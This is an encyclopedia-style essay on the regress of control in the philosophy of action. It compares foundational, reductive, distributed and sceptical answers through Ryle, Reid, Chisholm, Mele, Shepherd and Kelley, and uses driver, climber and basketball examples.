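# The regress of control: whether control must start somewhere or can belong to a whole

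## The argument that whatever controls must itself be controlled

The regress of control is a problem in the philosophy of action, which studies the difference between what people do and what merely happens to them. People mostly control one thing by controlling another. A driver turning left controls the car through the wheel, the wheel through her hands, and her hands through an intention to turn left. If she controls that intention through something else, such as a decision or a judgement that left is the quicker road, we can ask what controls that in turn. If nothing controls the intention, the car seems to be following something outside her control, and it is unclear in what sense *she* is steering. No one author put forward the whole problem. Its parts appear in separate debates about action, free will, autonomy and acting for reasons, often under other names.

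### Derivative and non-derivative control

Control here means an agent's or system's power to bring something into line with an aim and keep it there when conditions vary. In *The contours of control*, Shepherd (2013) shows why varying conditions matter with the example of a batter, Frankie, who shuts his eyes, swings wildly and hits a home run. Frankie intended a home run, his intention caused the swing, and the result matched the intention. Yet the home run was luck, because he would very likely have missed if the ball had come in an inch higher or a little faster. Shepherd therefore measures control by a success rate, which is how often an agent with the same intention would achieve what he intended across many trials in varied circumstances. A darts player who hits the bullseye in 11 of 100 such trials has control to degree 0.11 over hitting it. If 46 of the darts land within an inch,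 he has control to degree 0.46 over that looser result. The measure takes the intention as given, so it doesn't address whether the player controls having that intention in the first place.

An agent has *derivative* control over a thing when he controls it by controlling something else on which it depends. The driver has derivative control over the car and over the wheel. Control is *non-derivative* when the agent does not have it by controlling anything else. Philosophers of free will often call this direct control, and Mele (2016), in *Direct control*, remarks that they have said little about what it is. He proposes that if someone directly controls a thing, he does not control it *only* by controlling something else. A man who drags a log to a woodpile controls the log only by way of the rope, and the rope only by way of his own bodily movements, so he directly controls neither. Someone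 can control the same object directly or only derivatively. He can raise his right arm in the ordinary way, or he can tie a rope round it and haul it up with his left, and by Mele's condition he has no direct control over the right arm while he is hauling.

### The argument in steps

Three claims, each of which looks reasonable alone, produce the problem:

1. An agent controls something.
2. Whatever an agent controls, she controls by way of something else that she also controls.
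3. Chains of this kind neither come back round to an earlier link nor run on for ever.

They cannot all be true. Suppose the driver controls the car. By premise 2 there is a second thing that she controls, by way of which she controls the car. Premise 2 applies to that as well and supplies a third, and it never stops applying, because every new link is itself something she controls. So either the chain at some point reuses a link, which makes a circle, or it goes on without end, and premise 3 excludes both. If the chain simply stops, its last link is something she controls with nothing behind it, and premise 2 is false. (The circle is closer than it looks. If a person controls only finitely many things, as seems likely for a creature with a finite brain, premises 1 and 2 already force a circle on their own, since a chain that never stops must sooner or later run out of new links.)

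Premise 2 combines two claims, and most of the later disagreement depends on distinguishing them. The first is that an agent always controls a thing through some intermediary. The second, the *transfer principle*, is that a thing gives an agent control over its effects only if the agent also controls that thing. Ordinary cases support the principle. If the driver's hand spasms and jerks the wheel to the left, her hand turns the wheel and the wheel turns the car, but she controls neither the wheel nor the car because she does not control her hand. This is true even if she wanted to go left. The principle may still fail for intentions, which this example does not test.

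### Five possible answers

Since the premises conflict, at least one has to go. The possible answers differ in what they give up.

| Answer | The driver's case | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational view | She controls her choice to turn left in its own right | The claim that she always needs an intermediary |
| Reductive view | Her intention steers her hands, and she need not control the intention | The transfer principle |
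| Distributed view | Control belongs to the organised working of her perception, intention and movement, and to no one of them alone | The picture of control as something each link has separately |
| Endless chain | Behind the intention is something else she controls, and behind that another thing, with no last one | The ban on chains that run on for ever |
| Sceptical view | She lacks the control that ultimate responsibility would need | Premise 1, at least for control of that kind |

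Some defenders of the foundational view add that the agent herself, as a lasting thing, causes her choice, rather than any event or state inside her. Philosophers call this agent causation. The reductive view is rooted in the causal theory of action, on which a movement is an intentional action because of its causal connection to certain mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* describes this as possibly the most widely accepted theory of intentional action. Galen Strawson is the best-known defender of the sceptical answer, in an argument about moral responsibility.

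A similar regress arises in the theory of knowledge, where the chain consists of reasons. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017), in *The Regress Problem*, imagine someone who believes a venomous snake is under his bed because a neighbour told him of an escape. He trusts the neighbour because of a text message from the police, trusts the police because of the word of the zoo's director, and so on. The ancient sceptics who followed Agrippa concluded that anyone in this position has only three options, all bad. He can give reasons without end, stop at a reason that has no reason behind it, or argue in a circle. Foundationalists, following Aristotle, accept the stopping point and hold that some beliefs need no support from others. Coherentists hold that justification belongs first to a whole system of beliefs, and that a single belief is justified only by its place in that system. Infinitists accept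 the endless chain.

The reductive view does not fit well with either the foundational view, that control starts somewhere, or the view that control belongs to the entire system. On the reductive view, the driver's chain starts with her intention, which looks like a foundation, but defenders of the foundational view want a starting point that the driver *controls*. Control also does not seem to belong to the whole system, since one intention can do the steering.

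Both camps can try to absorb the reductive view. Someone could call any starting point a foundation, whether or not the agent controls it. The two-way choice would then cover the reductive view, but the word "foundation" would no longer mark the point in dispute, which is whether the driver has to control her intention. A defender of the distributed view might object that an intention can't steer a car without eyesight, motor skill and the feel of the wheel, so the supposed starting point was part of a larger whole all along. This is a serious objection, but someone who holds the reductive view can agree that steering requires all of these and still deny that the control belongs to them jointly.

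The two-way choice does follow under certain conditions. Suppose that the driver controls something, that no chain is endless, and that the transfer principle holds without exception. Then either she controls something with no intermediary, which serves as a foundation, or her chain loops back on itself and any control belongs to the loop as a whole. Without the transfer principle, her control could also come from an intention that she does not control, so the choice between foundation and whole depends on that principle.

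### Ryle's regress of acts of will

The best-known relative of the argument comes from the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he set out to refute a picture of the mind that he traced mainly to Descartes. On this picture, an arm's going up is an action rather than a mere event when a prior act of will (a "volition") causes it. The book's chapter on the will raises several objections, and the following one is relevant here.

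1. According to the theory, a movement such as pulling a trigger is voluntary because a volition caused it.
2. People also do things in their minds that deserve praise or blame, such as concentrating on algebra. The theory has to cover these too, so it is fair to ask of any mental act, volitions included, whether it is voluntary.
3. Suppose the volition to pull the trigger is not voluntary. If the man cannot help willing it, Ryle argues, it is absurd to call his pulling the trigger voluntary.
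4. Suppose instead that the volition is voluntary. By the theory's own account an earlier volition must have caused it, a still earlier one must have caused that, and so on without end.

Ryle considers the reply that volitions are the wrong type of thing to be either voluntary or involuntary. He answers that they would then also seem to be the wrong type of thing to be virtuous or wicked, which moralists who base their judgements on the will could hardly welcome. Replacing volitions with choices does not help either. Choosing can itself be voluntary, so the chooser would first have to choose to choose.

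Ryle uses the same form of argument against the idea that an action is intelligent because the agent planned it intelligently beforehand. Planning can also be shrewd or silly, so shrewd planning would itself have to be shrewdly planned. Ryle thinks the mistake is to suppose that a performance "inherits" its intelligence from an earlier operation in the head. What separates sensible operations from silly ones, he says, is "not their parentage but their procedure". If control were like intelligence in this respect, we would look for it in how the driver handles the wheel as she turns, and where her intention came from would matter much less.

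The argument about volitions proves that no theory can explain *every* voluntary act by an earlier voluntary act. It does not prove that nothing is voluntary, and Ryle never thought so. In Ryle's view, a boy who ties a granny knot when he should have tied a reef knot is at fault if he had learned to tie reef knots, nobody forced him, and he was not paying attention. Judging him at fault does not require finding a hidden act of will. The argument also does not refute the foundational view, because Ryle limits step 4 to volitions that are voluntary "in the sense assumed by the theory". A foundationalist can reply that volitions are voluntary in their own right and need no earlier volition, though she must then explain what that means.

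Step 3 is weaker than it looks, because Ryle treats a volition that is not voluntary as one that the man *cannot help*, and these are different. The driver did not will herself into intending to turn left, but it hardly follows that she was compelled to intend it. If she would have dropped the intention on seeing a road-closed sign, it would be strange to say that she could not help having it. To rule out a source like this intention, Ryle would need something like the transfer principle, but he only asserts that the alternative is absurd.

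Shepherd (2014), in *Deciding as Intentional Action*, finds the same difficulty in ordinary decisions, without any talk of volitions. When the basketball player Magic Johnson drove to the basket late in a game of the 1987 NBA Finals, he intended to take a hook shot, and that intention could guide his movements. A decision lacks such a guide. Before President Truman decided to drop atomic bombs on Japan, he intended to decide what to do, but he did not yet intend to decide on *bombing*, so his intention could not guide him towards one option over another. Perhaps he controlled the decision through his judgement about what was best, but Shepherd points out that we then need to know whether he controlled the judgement, and a similar problem recurs one step back. Shepherd thinks he can solve it by looking at skilled deliberation and the role of attention. He also cites Wayne Wu, who gives up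 the assumption that created the problem and finds it plausible that people control their deliberating and that deciding is just its automatic end.

### When a regress does harm

An endless series is not an objection by itself. Disputes over regress arguments are usually about whether the regress is vicious or benign, as Huemer (2016) observes. If it is true that snow is white, then it is also true that it is true that snow is white, and so on. This regress is benign because the first truth depends only on the colour of snow, and each later truth follows from the one before it. In Ryle's regress, each step depends on the next. Pulling the trigger is voluntary only if the volition behind it is voluntary, and the same goes for that volition and the one behind it. Since each volition is a separate act that comes before the act it produces, a man would have to complete infinitely many of them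 before his finger moved. That may not be a contradiction, but it is hopeless as an account of how people act.

Even with unlimited time, the regress could have another fault. Suppose a woman explains why she has a bag of sugar by saying that a neighbour gave it to her, that the neighbour got it from someone else, and so on back without a first owner. Each handover explains why the next person has the sugar, but not how there came to be any sugar to hand over. If control is like the sugar, in that a link must have it before passing it on, then making the chain longer never explains why there is any control at all.

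Not all dependence works like a handover, however. The driver's hands might give her control over the wheel because they turn it left when she aims left and correct it when the car drifts. That she also controls her hands could be a further fact, and no part of what gives her control over the wheel. If so, a longer chain would be harmless but unnecessary. The transfer principle rules this out, since it makes her control over her hands a condition of her control over the wheel. So no one can first settle whether the regress of control is vicious and then use the result to choose among the five answers, because whether it is vicious depends on the same principle that divides them. There is also no agreed general test for viciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Infinite Regress Arguments* leave open whether all vicious regresses are vicious for the same reason.

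Philosophers have also used the threat of a regress as a reason to believe in a stopping point. Small, in *Basic Action and Practical Knowledge*, sets out this reasoning for action. People do many things by doing other things, but if deliberation is ever to lead to action, a plan must at some point specify means that the agent can take without further planning. There must then be some things she can just do, which philosophers call basic actions. This natural thought gives the foundational view its most obvious candidate for a first link, but *Must There Be Basic Action?* argues at length that no argument compels us to accept basic actions.

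## The view that something is controlled in its own right

Defenders of the foundational view disagree about what comes first in a chain of control. Some say it is the agent herself, others a mental act of willing, and others the choice at the moment she makes it. They agree that a driver could not steer anything if she could control each thing only by controlling something else.

### Why control seems to need a starting point

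In *The Will*, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid mentions a gentleman who used to call for a chessboard when he was in agony from gout. As the game drew him in, he felt less pain. He controlled the pain through his attention, and his attention through the game. But applying himself to the game while he was suffering took great effort, and it is hard to think of anything else he did to make that effort. If he had needed a technique for making it, another technique for applying the first, and so on, he would never have started playing.

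Derivative control therefore seems to require control that is not derivative. If all of the gentleman's control came from his control over something further back, it would be as unexplained as the bag of sugar with no first owner. Experience also supports this view, since people who choose or try do not usually notice themselves operating something else that does the choosing or trying for them. In *On the Liberty of Moral Agents* (1788), Reid thinks it very probable that we would not have the idea of active power if we were not conscious of exerting ourselves.

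Neither consideration is decisive. The first assumes that control works like the sugar, which defenders of the reductive view deny. The second proves little by itself, since someone could fail to notice an intermediary, just as a man who reaches for a cup does not notice which muscles he contracts. Still, anyone who accepts the transfer principle and thinks that people control things has good reason to look for something that people control directly.

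### The agent as cause

Reid's own candidate was the person. He defined the liberty of a moral agent as "a power over the determinations of his own will", meaning his decisions or acts of willing. He reasoned that a determination is an effect, so it must have a cause with the power to produce it, either the person whose will it is or some other being. If the person caused it, he acted freely and deserves the credit or blame; otherwise the deed belongs to the being that caused it. Reid did not count a motive or an event as a third possibility, because he reserved the word "cause", in its strict sense, for beings that act. As Yeomans (2006) explains in *Thomas Reid and Some Regress Arguments*, Reid also thought that every power to do a thing is a power not to do it, so nobody has power over a determination that earlier events made inevitable.

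The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm took up the idea in a lecture nearly two centuries later. Chisholm (1964), in *Human Freedom and the Self*, begins with a line from Aristotle about a staff that moves a stone, a hand that moves the staff and a man who moves the hand. For Chisholm the chain ends with the man, and not with some event inside him. He reached this position by elimination. Human beings are responsible for what they do, but it is hard to see how they can be if other events cause every event in their actions, and no easier if nothing causes those events at all. The remaining possibility is that the agent causes some of them. (Late in life he changed his mind and decided that agent causation was a kind of causation by events after all.)

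According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will*, Timothy O'Connor takes a free decision to be a complex event, the agent's causing herself to have a certain intention. The driver's decision to turn left is her causing the intention to turn left, so she causes the intention but not the decision. Helen Steward describes agency as a power to act or refrain. In her view, events can help cause a free action along with the agent, provided that they do not make it inevitable.

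When the sun causes sunburn or water dissolves sugar, most philosophers think that events in the sun and the water do all the causing. Agent causation, by contrast, is supposed to be something that no set of events in the agent could amount to. Some recent defenders reply that this is less peculiar than it sounds, because things rather than events are the fundamental causes everywhere in nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the worry that an electron might then also be an undetermined source of what it does, and the difference between the electron and the driver would have to lie in her acting for a purpose. If so, being a first cause is not enough for control. Reid would have agreed, since he thought that a power over the will would be useless to a being without the judgement to direct it.

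### Reid's reply to the charge of an endless series of wills

Reid knew the regress argument well, and thought that Thomas Hobbes had been the first to use it. In the version he answers, liberty is simply the power to act as one wills. To say that a man has power to will something would then mean that he can will it if he wills to, which starts the same kind of endless series as Ryle's volitions. (Hobbes ridiculed the idea by stretching it to "will will will".)

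Reid replies that the argument depends on a definition of liberty that he doesn't share. His opponents mean the kind of liberty a prisoner gains when someone knocks off his fetters. Reid grants that this kind does not extend to the will, because external force cannot confine a will. His own kind, which he calls *moral* liberty, is the opposite of necessity. A man has it when he himself causes his determination, and he can cause it without first willing to. Yeomans concludes that, on this account, the agent's production of a volition is, strictly speaking, neither voluntary nor involuntary. Ryle thought that this would also put volitions beyond praise and blame, but Reid could answer that praise and blame depend on who caused the volition.

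Reid also considers an objection from common sense. People say that nothing is in our power except what depends on our will, which seems to imply that the will itself is not in our power. Reid answers that such sayings have unspoken exceptions. Someone who says that all things depend upon God does not mean that God depends upon God. He then argues that the will must be an exception too. Otherwise, an end that depends on a man's will would be in his power while his will, the necessary means to it, would not, which Reid calls a contradiction.

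With this argument Reid comes close to deriving the transfer principle from the relation of means to ends. He keeps this half of the premise that caused the trouble and gives up the other half, the claim that control always needs an intermediary. However, the argument depends on what "power" means. Yeomans points out that it works if "power" means a power to do the thing or not to do it. If it means only that the deed will follow if the man wills it, one can say without contradiction that the deed is in his power, whatever made him will it.

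A person does not have to start afresh with every action, either. Yeomans gives a large role to what Reid calls general fixed purposes, which are long-term resolutions to follow some course or rule whenever there is an opportunity, such as entering a profession or dealing honestly with people. An honest shopkeeper needs no second act of will to apply his resolution to the customer in front of him. Yeomans compares a man who decides to walk the dog once the basketball game is over. When the game ends, he acts on the earlier decision. If he had to decide again, he would presumably have to decide to act on that decision as well, and a new regress would arise between resolving and doing. On this account, temptation is mostly a temptation to reopen a question that the person has already settled.

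Resolutions make conduct easier to explain, but as Yeomans admits, they also seem to raise the further question of how the person formed them. Reid suggests that people form them around the passage from childhood to adulthood, with help from education. On his theory, the determination is still free only if the person caused it, so resolutions reduce the number of starting points but don't remove the need for one.

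Reid also did not think that anyone controls whether they have the power. He held that God gives it and can take it away ("His hook is in its nose", he writes of man as a creature), and that madness or bad habits can destroy it. The foundational view is therefore more modest than it can sound. The driver may be the starting point of her control over the car even though she had no say in becoming a creature that can decide where to drive.

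### Mental acts that are active by nature

Carl Ginet and Hugh McCann, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* groups as volitionists, place the starting point in a mental act that nothing, including the agent, needs to cause. On this approach, a bodily movement is an action because a volition causes it in the right way, but a volition is an act in itself. It needs no earlier volition to make it one, so *Agency* suggests that Ryle's regress argument begs the question against such a theory.

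Volitionists still have to say what makes a volition active. Ginet says basic actions have an "actish" quality. When a woman wills to move her arm, it seems to her as if she were directly making the event happen. Ginet stresses "as if" because he thinks people cannot really be causes in the way Reid believed. McCann puts less weight on how the act feels. He says a basic action is a spontaneous, creative undertaking that is intentional by its own nature, so no separate intention has to cause it.

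But as Ginet concedes, a scientist could produce an event with exactly this feel by stimulating the brain of someone who had no desire or intention to do anything of the kind. The person would hardly be exercising control, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same objection to McCann's built-in intentionality. McCann must then rely mainly on his other feature, spontaneity, and he maintains that nothing more basic explains it. A volitionist could rule the case out by adding that a genuine volition has no outside cause. But then the volition would be active partly because of where it came from, not purely because of what it is like in itself.

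Even if a volition needs no earlier volition to count as an act, Ginet's theory can also face a small regress when we ask why the person performed it. In one example, a woman has left her glasses in a room where her friend is asleep. She wants the glasses, and she would also like his company, though she knows he needs the sleep. She goes in. Ginet thinks she goes in *for the glasses* if, as she enters, she remembers wanting them and intends her entering to help satisfy that desire. His account doesn't require that the desire caused her to enter. But people form intentions for reasons too, and if explaining why she formed this one takes a further intention about it, and so on, the series has no end.

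### Control in the choice itself

Philosophers who disagree about causes often agree about when direct control occurs. Randolph Clarke writes that it "is exercised in acting, not before". O'Connor says that exerting active power is intrinsically a direct exercise of control over one's behaviour. Robert Kane, who does not rely on a special kind of causation by agents, says that control over certain choices occurs "then and there" rather than before them. On this version of the foundational view, making a choice is itself controlling it, so it is a mistake to look for a further thing that the chooser controls.

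Mele thinks these remarks leave open the basic question of what someone directly controls when he raises his hand. One answer, which Mele associates with the philosopher John Bishop, is that he directly controls the motion of his arm. Similarly, when he makes a decision, he directly controls the acquisition of an intention. On this view, control is always over something that is not itself an action, and the action is the exercise of that control. The other answer is that he directly controls the action itself, the raising or the deciding. Mele calls this the Knight-style conception, a name chosen to pair with Bishop's. He does not choose between the two answers.

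Direct control in Mele's sense is ordinary, and a person can have both direct and indirect control over the same decision. Suppose a man moving to another state for a new job looks at houses, talks to an estate agent and finally decides to buy one of the houses. His research gives him indirect control over what he will decide, and he exercises direct control when he decides. Direct control also differs from freedom. If everyone who acts intentionally exercises direct control, as Mele supposes for the sake of discussion, then so do very young children, who may not yet be capable of acting freely.

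Direct control need not be complete. Mele imagines an experiment in which Sol has to press either the Q key or the P key whenever he hears a tone. A device in the keyboard gives the key a small, truly random chance of sticking each time. When Sol fully presses P, he does not have complete control over whether he does so, but that is no reason to deny that he has direct control over it, or at least over the movement of his finger. Mele thinks the same is true if the device is instead in Sol's brain, where it occasionally stops an intention from leading to any attempt at all.

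Chance is harder to dismiss when it affects the decision itself. Bob has agreed to toss a coin at noon to start a school football game, and a gambler offers him $50 to wait until 12:02. Bob judges it best to keep his word and does all he can to talk himself into doing so, but at noon he decides to cheat. If nothing beforehand made that decision inevitable, he could have decided to toss the coin on time with exactly the same past and laws of nature. His efforts before noon are the same in both cases, so the difference between the two decisions looks like luck.

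O'Connor thinks that Bob's problem is his lack of agent-causal power. Mele replies that the problem remains even if Bob has this power. Bob causes himself to intend to cheat, but with the same past he might have caused the opposite intention, and that difference looks just as lucky. An agent-causal theorist can say that the difference is a matter of how Bob exercises his free will, but this assumes that causing an intention is enough to control it, which is the point in dispute. Mele proposes that responsibility can start small. A little boy who decides not to snatch his sister's toy deserves some credit even if there was a chance that he would snatch it, and as he grows up his earlier choices affect how likely he is to choose well later.

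Kane's answer to the problem of luck shows how easily control over a choice can come to depend on control over something earlier. In a moral conflict, he says, a person tries to make both the moral choice and the selfish one at the same time. Whichever she makes, she has succeeded at something she was trying to do. He compares her to a man who hits a glass tabletop to shatter it. The man may well be responsible for breaking it even if it was undetermined whether the glass would shatter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this seems right only because we presume that the man struck the blow freely. The efforts behind the choice must then be free as well. Kane says that they reflect character shaped by earlier free choices, but this cannot explain how the first such efforts in someone's life are free.

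### Does the agent cause her causing?

Two of Reid's own principles may restart the regress that agent causation was supposed to stop. He held that every change has a cause, and that a cause produces its effect only by exerting its power.

1. When the driver causes her intention to turn left, she exerts her power to cause it.
2. If that exertion is a change, it must have a cause too.
3. If something other than the driver caused it, then by Reid's standard the deed belongs to that other thing.
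4. If the driver caused it, she must have exerted her power in order to exert her power, and the same question arises about this earlier exertion.

Yeomans finds this argument in William Rowe's work on Reid. Rowe also considers avoiding the problem by denying that an exertion is an event in the same sense as a bodily movement. A movement is a change that something undergoes, whereas to exert oneself is to produce a change. Yeomans thinks this solution is correct, though Rowe found it implausible.

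O'Connor's account of decisions gives a more natural version of the reply. The agent causes an intention, and her action consists in causing it, so the action is not a further effect that needs its own producer. Bishop, who does not believe in agent causation himself, defends the theory on this point, saying that critics misread it as claiming that agents cause their actions. Someone who prefers to say that the agent controls the action itself can reach a similar result. Mele suggests that an agent's exercising direct control over a decision might just be her making it. If it were some other act, her control over the decision would be indirect.

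The reply blocks the regress, but it still allows causings to be explained. When lightning starts a brush fire, we can ask why the flash caused a fire on this occasion, and "because of the drought" is a good answer. We should also be able to ask why the driver caused this intention, and perhaps her reasons for turning left will answer that. The agent-causal theorist must deny that the driver needs to perform a second act of causing in order to perform the first. If exertions are changes, this means giving up Reid's principle that every change has a cause.

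It also means that the foundational view must qualify the transfer principle, because the driver's exertion gives her control over her intention although she does not control the exertion by any further act. Someone who holds the reductive view will ask why the intention could not be exempt too. The best answer is that an exertion is something the driver does, while an intention is a state she is in. This difference is real, but it takes further argument to show that control depends on it.

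### Why at one moment and not another?

The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad objected that causation by a lasting thing leaves the timing of its effects unexplained. Suppose that at 8:14 the driver forms her intention to turn left. She also existed at 8:13, and she will still exist at 8:15. If the driver herself is the cause of the intention, the cause was there all along and does not help to explain why the intention arose when it did. Causes that are events seem to avoid this difficulty because they happen at particular times. If seeing a road sign at 8:14 made her form the intention, the time of the sighting helps to explain the time of the intention.

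An agent-causal theorist could say that the intention arose at 8:14 because that is when the driver exerted her power. This gives the cause a time but doesn't explain why she exerted her power then. The exertion also begins to look like an ordinary event, and the reply to the previous objection depended on its not being one. Perhaps an exertion can happen at a time without being a change that the agent undergoes, but its timing would still be unexplained.

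Yeomans finds a better answer in Reid's fixed purposes. If a woman has resolved to deal honestly with people and a cashier hands her too much change, her resolution and the opportunity together explain why she returns the extra money at that moment. This works well for actions that carry out a resolution, but it doesn't explain why she formed the resolution when she did.

Clarke has proposed a theory in which agents and events cause the same decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with Leo, who sees reasons both to tell the truth and to lie, and intends to make up his mind *now*. That intention and his awareness of the reasons for honesty might cause him to decide to tell the truth, but they do not guarantee that he will. He will do so only if he, the agent, also causes the decision. Because his intention to decide now is among the causes, it helps explain why the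 decision occurs when it does. Steward and others who accept several equally basic kinds of cause can explain the timing in a similar way, because on their view a thing causes an effect only when changes in that thing also cause it. Philosophers still dispute whether causation by agents and causation by events can be combined in this way.

A defender can also question how much explanation Broad can fairly demand. If earlier events leave it open whether Leo will decide at noon or a minute later, nobody can fully explain why he decided at noon, whatever kind of cause produced the decision. The objection is therefore strongest against theories on which the agent alone causes her intention. Theories that also count events as causes can answer it. But if the driver's seeing the sign and wanting the quicker road explain both what she decides and when she decides it, a critic will ask why those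 events, operating in the right way, could not have given her control of the car without any further causing on her part.

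## The view that control ends in states that are not controlled

In the 1960s the American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that the reasons for which people act are also causes of what they do. The driver wants to get home early and believes that the left turn is quicker, and this desire and belief cause her hands to turn the wheel. If she would also like to look at a house for sale on that road, she has two reasons for turning left but may be acting on only one of them. Magill explains in *Actions, Intentions, and Awareness and Causal Deviancy* that without causation we could not tell her real reason from a mere rationalisation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, early modern writers such as Hobbes and Hume had already traced actions to desires or acts of will, and a modern version of the idea appeals to intentions.

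If causation by such states is enough for control, the chain that leads back from the car can end with the driver's intention, which she does not have to control.

### The climber who lets go

Davidson himself gave the best-known reason to doubt that causation by the right states is enough. A climber is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and the danger. He knows he could do this by loosening his hold, and the thought unnerves him so much that he loses his grip. His desire and belief caused the movement they gave him a reason to make, but he did not let go intentionally and hardly seems to have controlled his hand. Harry Frankfurt described a similar case, in which a man at a party has agreed to spill his drink as the signal for a robbery. When the moment comes, he is so nervous that his hand trembles and the drink spills.

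Philosophers call this deviant causation. In both examples the deviation occurs between the mental state and the movement, but it can also occur after the movement. In a case that Shepherd takes from Davidson, Jones shoots at a man and misses widely, but the noise frightens a herd of pigs, which trample the man to death. A causal theorist therefore has to add that the state must cause the action *in the right way*. If "the right way" only means "the way that leaves the agent in control", her explanation of control is circular.

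Magill divides the attempts to do better into two groups. Some philosophers look for a special state. Dorothy Mitchell, for instance, thinks an intention that accompanies the action causes it almost at once, so nerves have no time to interfere. John Bishop replies that even such an intention could unsettle someone "at the very last minute". Other philosophers look for a special relation between the state and the movement, such as the movement being sensitive to what the agent intends.

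Magill suggests instead that the right cause must be something whose operation the climber cannot be directly aware of, because his nerves come from his awareness of what he is contemplating. Magill proposes a mechanism, the will, that responds to people's attitudes in ways that training and habit have shaped. This solves the climber case, but Magill concedes that his description does not rule out a neuroscientist operating someone's body through the same mechanism.

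### Control as repeatable success

Shepherd asks what it is to possess control before he asks what it is to exercise it. He thinks it is nearly right to say that someone exercises control to the extent that her behaviour matches her intention, provided that the intention causes the behaviour non-deviantly. But if he could not explain "non-deviantly" independently, his account would amount to saying that people exercise control when they match their behaviour to their intentions in a controlled way.

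Shepherd takes the content of an intention to be a plan. A basketball player's plan might be to face the basket, find the rim, aim just beyond its front edge, follow through and score. Her behaviour can match the plan fully or partly. Her degree of control is the rate at which she reaches a given level of match, as with the darts player's 11 bullseyes in 100 trials. Shepherd adds that the possible circumstances must form a "sufficiently large and well-selected set", and that in each of them she must have the intention and try to carry it out.

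The degree of control a person has depends on which set of circumstances we consider. Shepherd's example is Nic, who normally makes 91 per cent of his free throws but, in front of a screaming crowd, misses one that would have saved the game. We measure his "cold" control over circumstances without fear or other interfering motives, and his "hot" control over circumstances that include them. We can also choose whether to vary the surroundings. A darts player who is good in his own pub with his own darts, but poor elsewhere, has more "narrow" than "wide" control. Shepherd doubts that anything precise corresponds to a person's total control.

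With this measure in hand, he can say when an intention causes behaviour non-deviantly on a particular occasion. There are two conditions:

1. The level of match that the agent reaches is within her normal range, across a well-selected set of circumstances that includes this one.
2. The behaviour comes about through a causal pathway that is normally responsible for her successes at that level.

"Normal" here is a statistical term. An agent *exercises* control to degree *D* when her behaviour matches her plan to at least that degree and meets these conditions.

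Suppose that Dwight, who makes half his free throws, makes one and misses the next, with no relevant difference in how the two shots came about. Shepherd attributes the different results to noise and denies that Dwight exercised more control when the ball went in. The account therefore treats degrees of exercised control as ranges rather than exact numbers.

### Two climbers and a hundred attempts

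To see how this account excludes deviant causation, suppose that a climber no longer merely wishes to let go of the rope but intends to. Suppose also that he tries to carry out this intention in 100 circumstances that differ in the wind, the wetness of the rope and how tired he is, and that a second, much more nervous climber does the same. The numbers below are invented.

| | Steady climber | Nervous climber |
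|---|---|---|
| Opens his hand and the rope goes | 93 | 5 |
| Trembles and the rope goes | 2 | 75 |
| Keeps hold of the rope | 5 | 20 |
| Degree of control he possesses | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Share of successes that come from trembling | about 2% | about 94% |

The steady climber's score of 0.95 includes the two occasions when he trembled, because at this stage any success counts if the intention helped to cause it. The second condition separates these two from the rest, because trembling accounts for only 2 of his 95 successes and so is not a pathway normally responsible for them. He has a great deal of control, but he does not exercise it when he trembles and loses his hold on the rope, which is the verdict we wanted about Davidson's climber.

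The nervous climber is a harder case. Trembling produces 75 of his 80 successes, so the definition, read literally, makes it his normal pathway, and he exercises control when his shaking hand drops the rope. Shepherd does not expect such cases, because he holds that pathways like this one have low success rates in any well-selected set. That is probably true of most people and most tasks, but only because nerves seldom produce the intended movement.

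### Kelley's three conditions

Kelley, in *A Control Theory of Action*, is willing to say that Davidson's climber has a little control over dropping his companion. In her theory, an action is a movement that the mover controls, and "movement" includes mental changes such as imagining a sunrise. Control is always control of a movement under some description. A man who raises his arm and knocks over a cup may control the movement as an arm-raising but not as a cup-spilling. Three conditions have to hold:

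- **Aim.** While the movement is happening, the agent represents it as something to be brought about, and this representation belongs to her and not merely to some subsystem in her.
- **Modal.** The match between her aim and the movement is no accident. It would still have occurred if the circumstances, or the content of her aim, had been slightly different.
- **Explanatory.** Her aim is part of the explanation of this non-accidental success. The explanation also consists largely of facts about her own body and mind, or else of outside facts that she makes use of as a means.

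The modal condition covers two kinds of non-accidental success. One basketball player can make an ordinary free throw when she is tired, in cold air or on an outdoor court. Another can succeed only in very precise conditions, but in those conditions she can choose to drop the ball straight through the net or bounce it in off the backboard or the front rim. Both have considerable control, but Shepherd's measure captures the first player's skill better, because he varies the circumstances while keeping the intention the same.

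The explanatory condition deals with success that is reliable but has the wrong source. People digest reliably in all sorts of circumstances, so if someone with a gurgling stomach forms the aim of digesting, her aim does not help explain why she digests. In another of Kelley's cases, a man intends to kick his leg. Unknown to him, his doctor can read minds and immediately taps his knee with a hammer, and would have done so despite all sorts of obstacles. The man's aim helps explain the kick, since it prompted the doctor. But the doctor controls the kick, because too much of the explanation concerns the doctor, whom the man was not using. If the man had known about the doctor and relied on him, he would have had some control too.

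Kelley's main argument for the theory starts from the variety of actions. A leopard steers its attack on its prey from start to finish, while a frog shoots out its tongue at a fly. Some actions come from intentions, others from desires or from judgements about what is good. From such differences she reasons as follows:

1. Each kind of action involves its own kind of control by the mover.
2. Each of these kinds of control marks off a kind of action.
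3. So no single kind of control could mark off action in general.
4. Whatever marks off a kind of action is a form of what marks off action.
5. So action in general is marked off by control of one's own movement, of whatever kind.

This is how red, blue and yellow are related to being coloured. The conclusion is attractive because it lets rival theories of action describe different forms of the same thing. But the argument depends mostly on its first premise, which Kelley reaches by conjecturing what the examples have in common. She also limits the argument to actions that succeed by the agent's own standards, which excludes acid eroding metal. Her theory isn't entirely causal, since an aim can explain success without causing it, as when someone aims to please God and pleases God simply by having that aim.

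### Why the intention can be the end of the chain

None of Kelley's conditions requires the agent to control her aim, and Shepherd's measure takes the intention as given. There is good reason for this, because success is measured against an aim. We can ask whether the driver's hands did what she intended because her intention is the standard. To ask in the same sense whether her intention was successful, we would need a further aim for it to match, and usually she has none.

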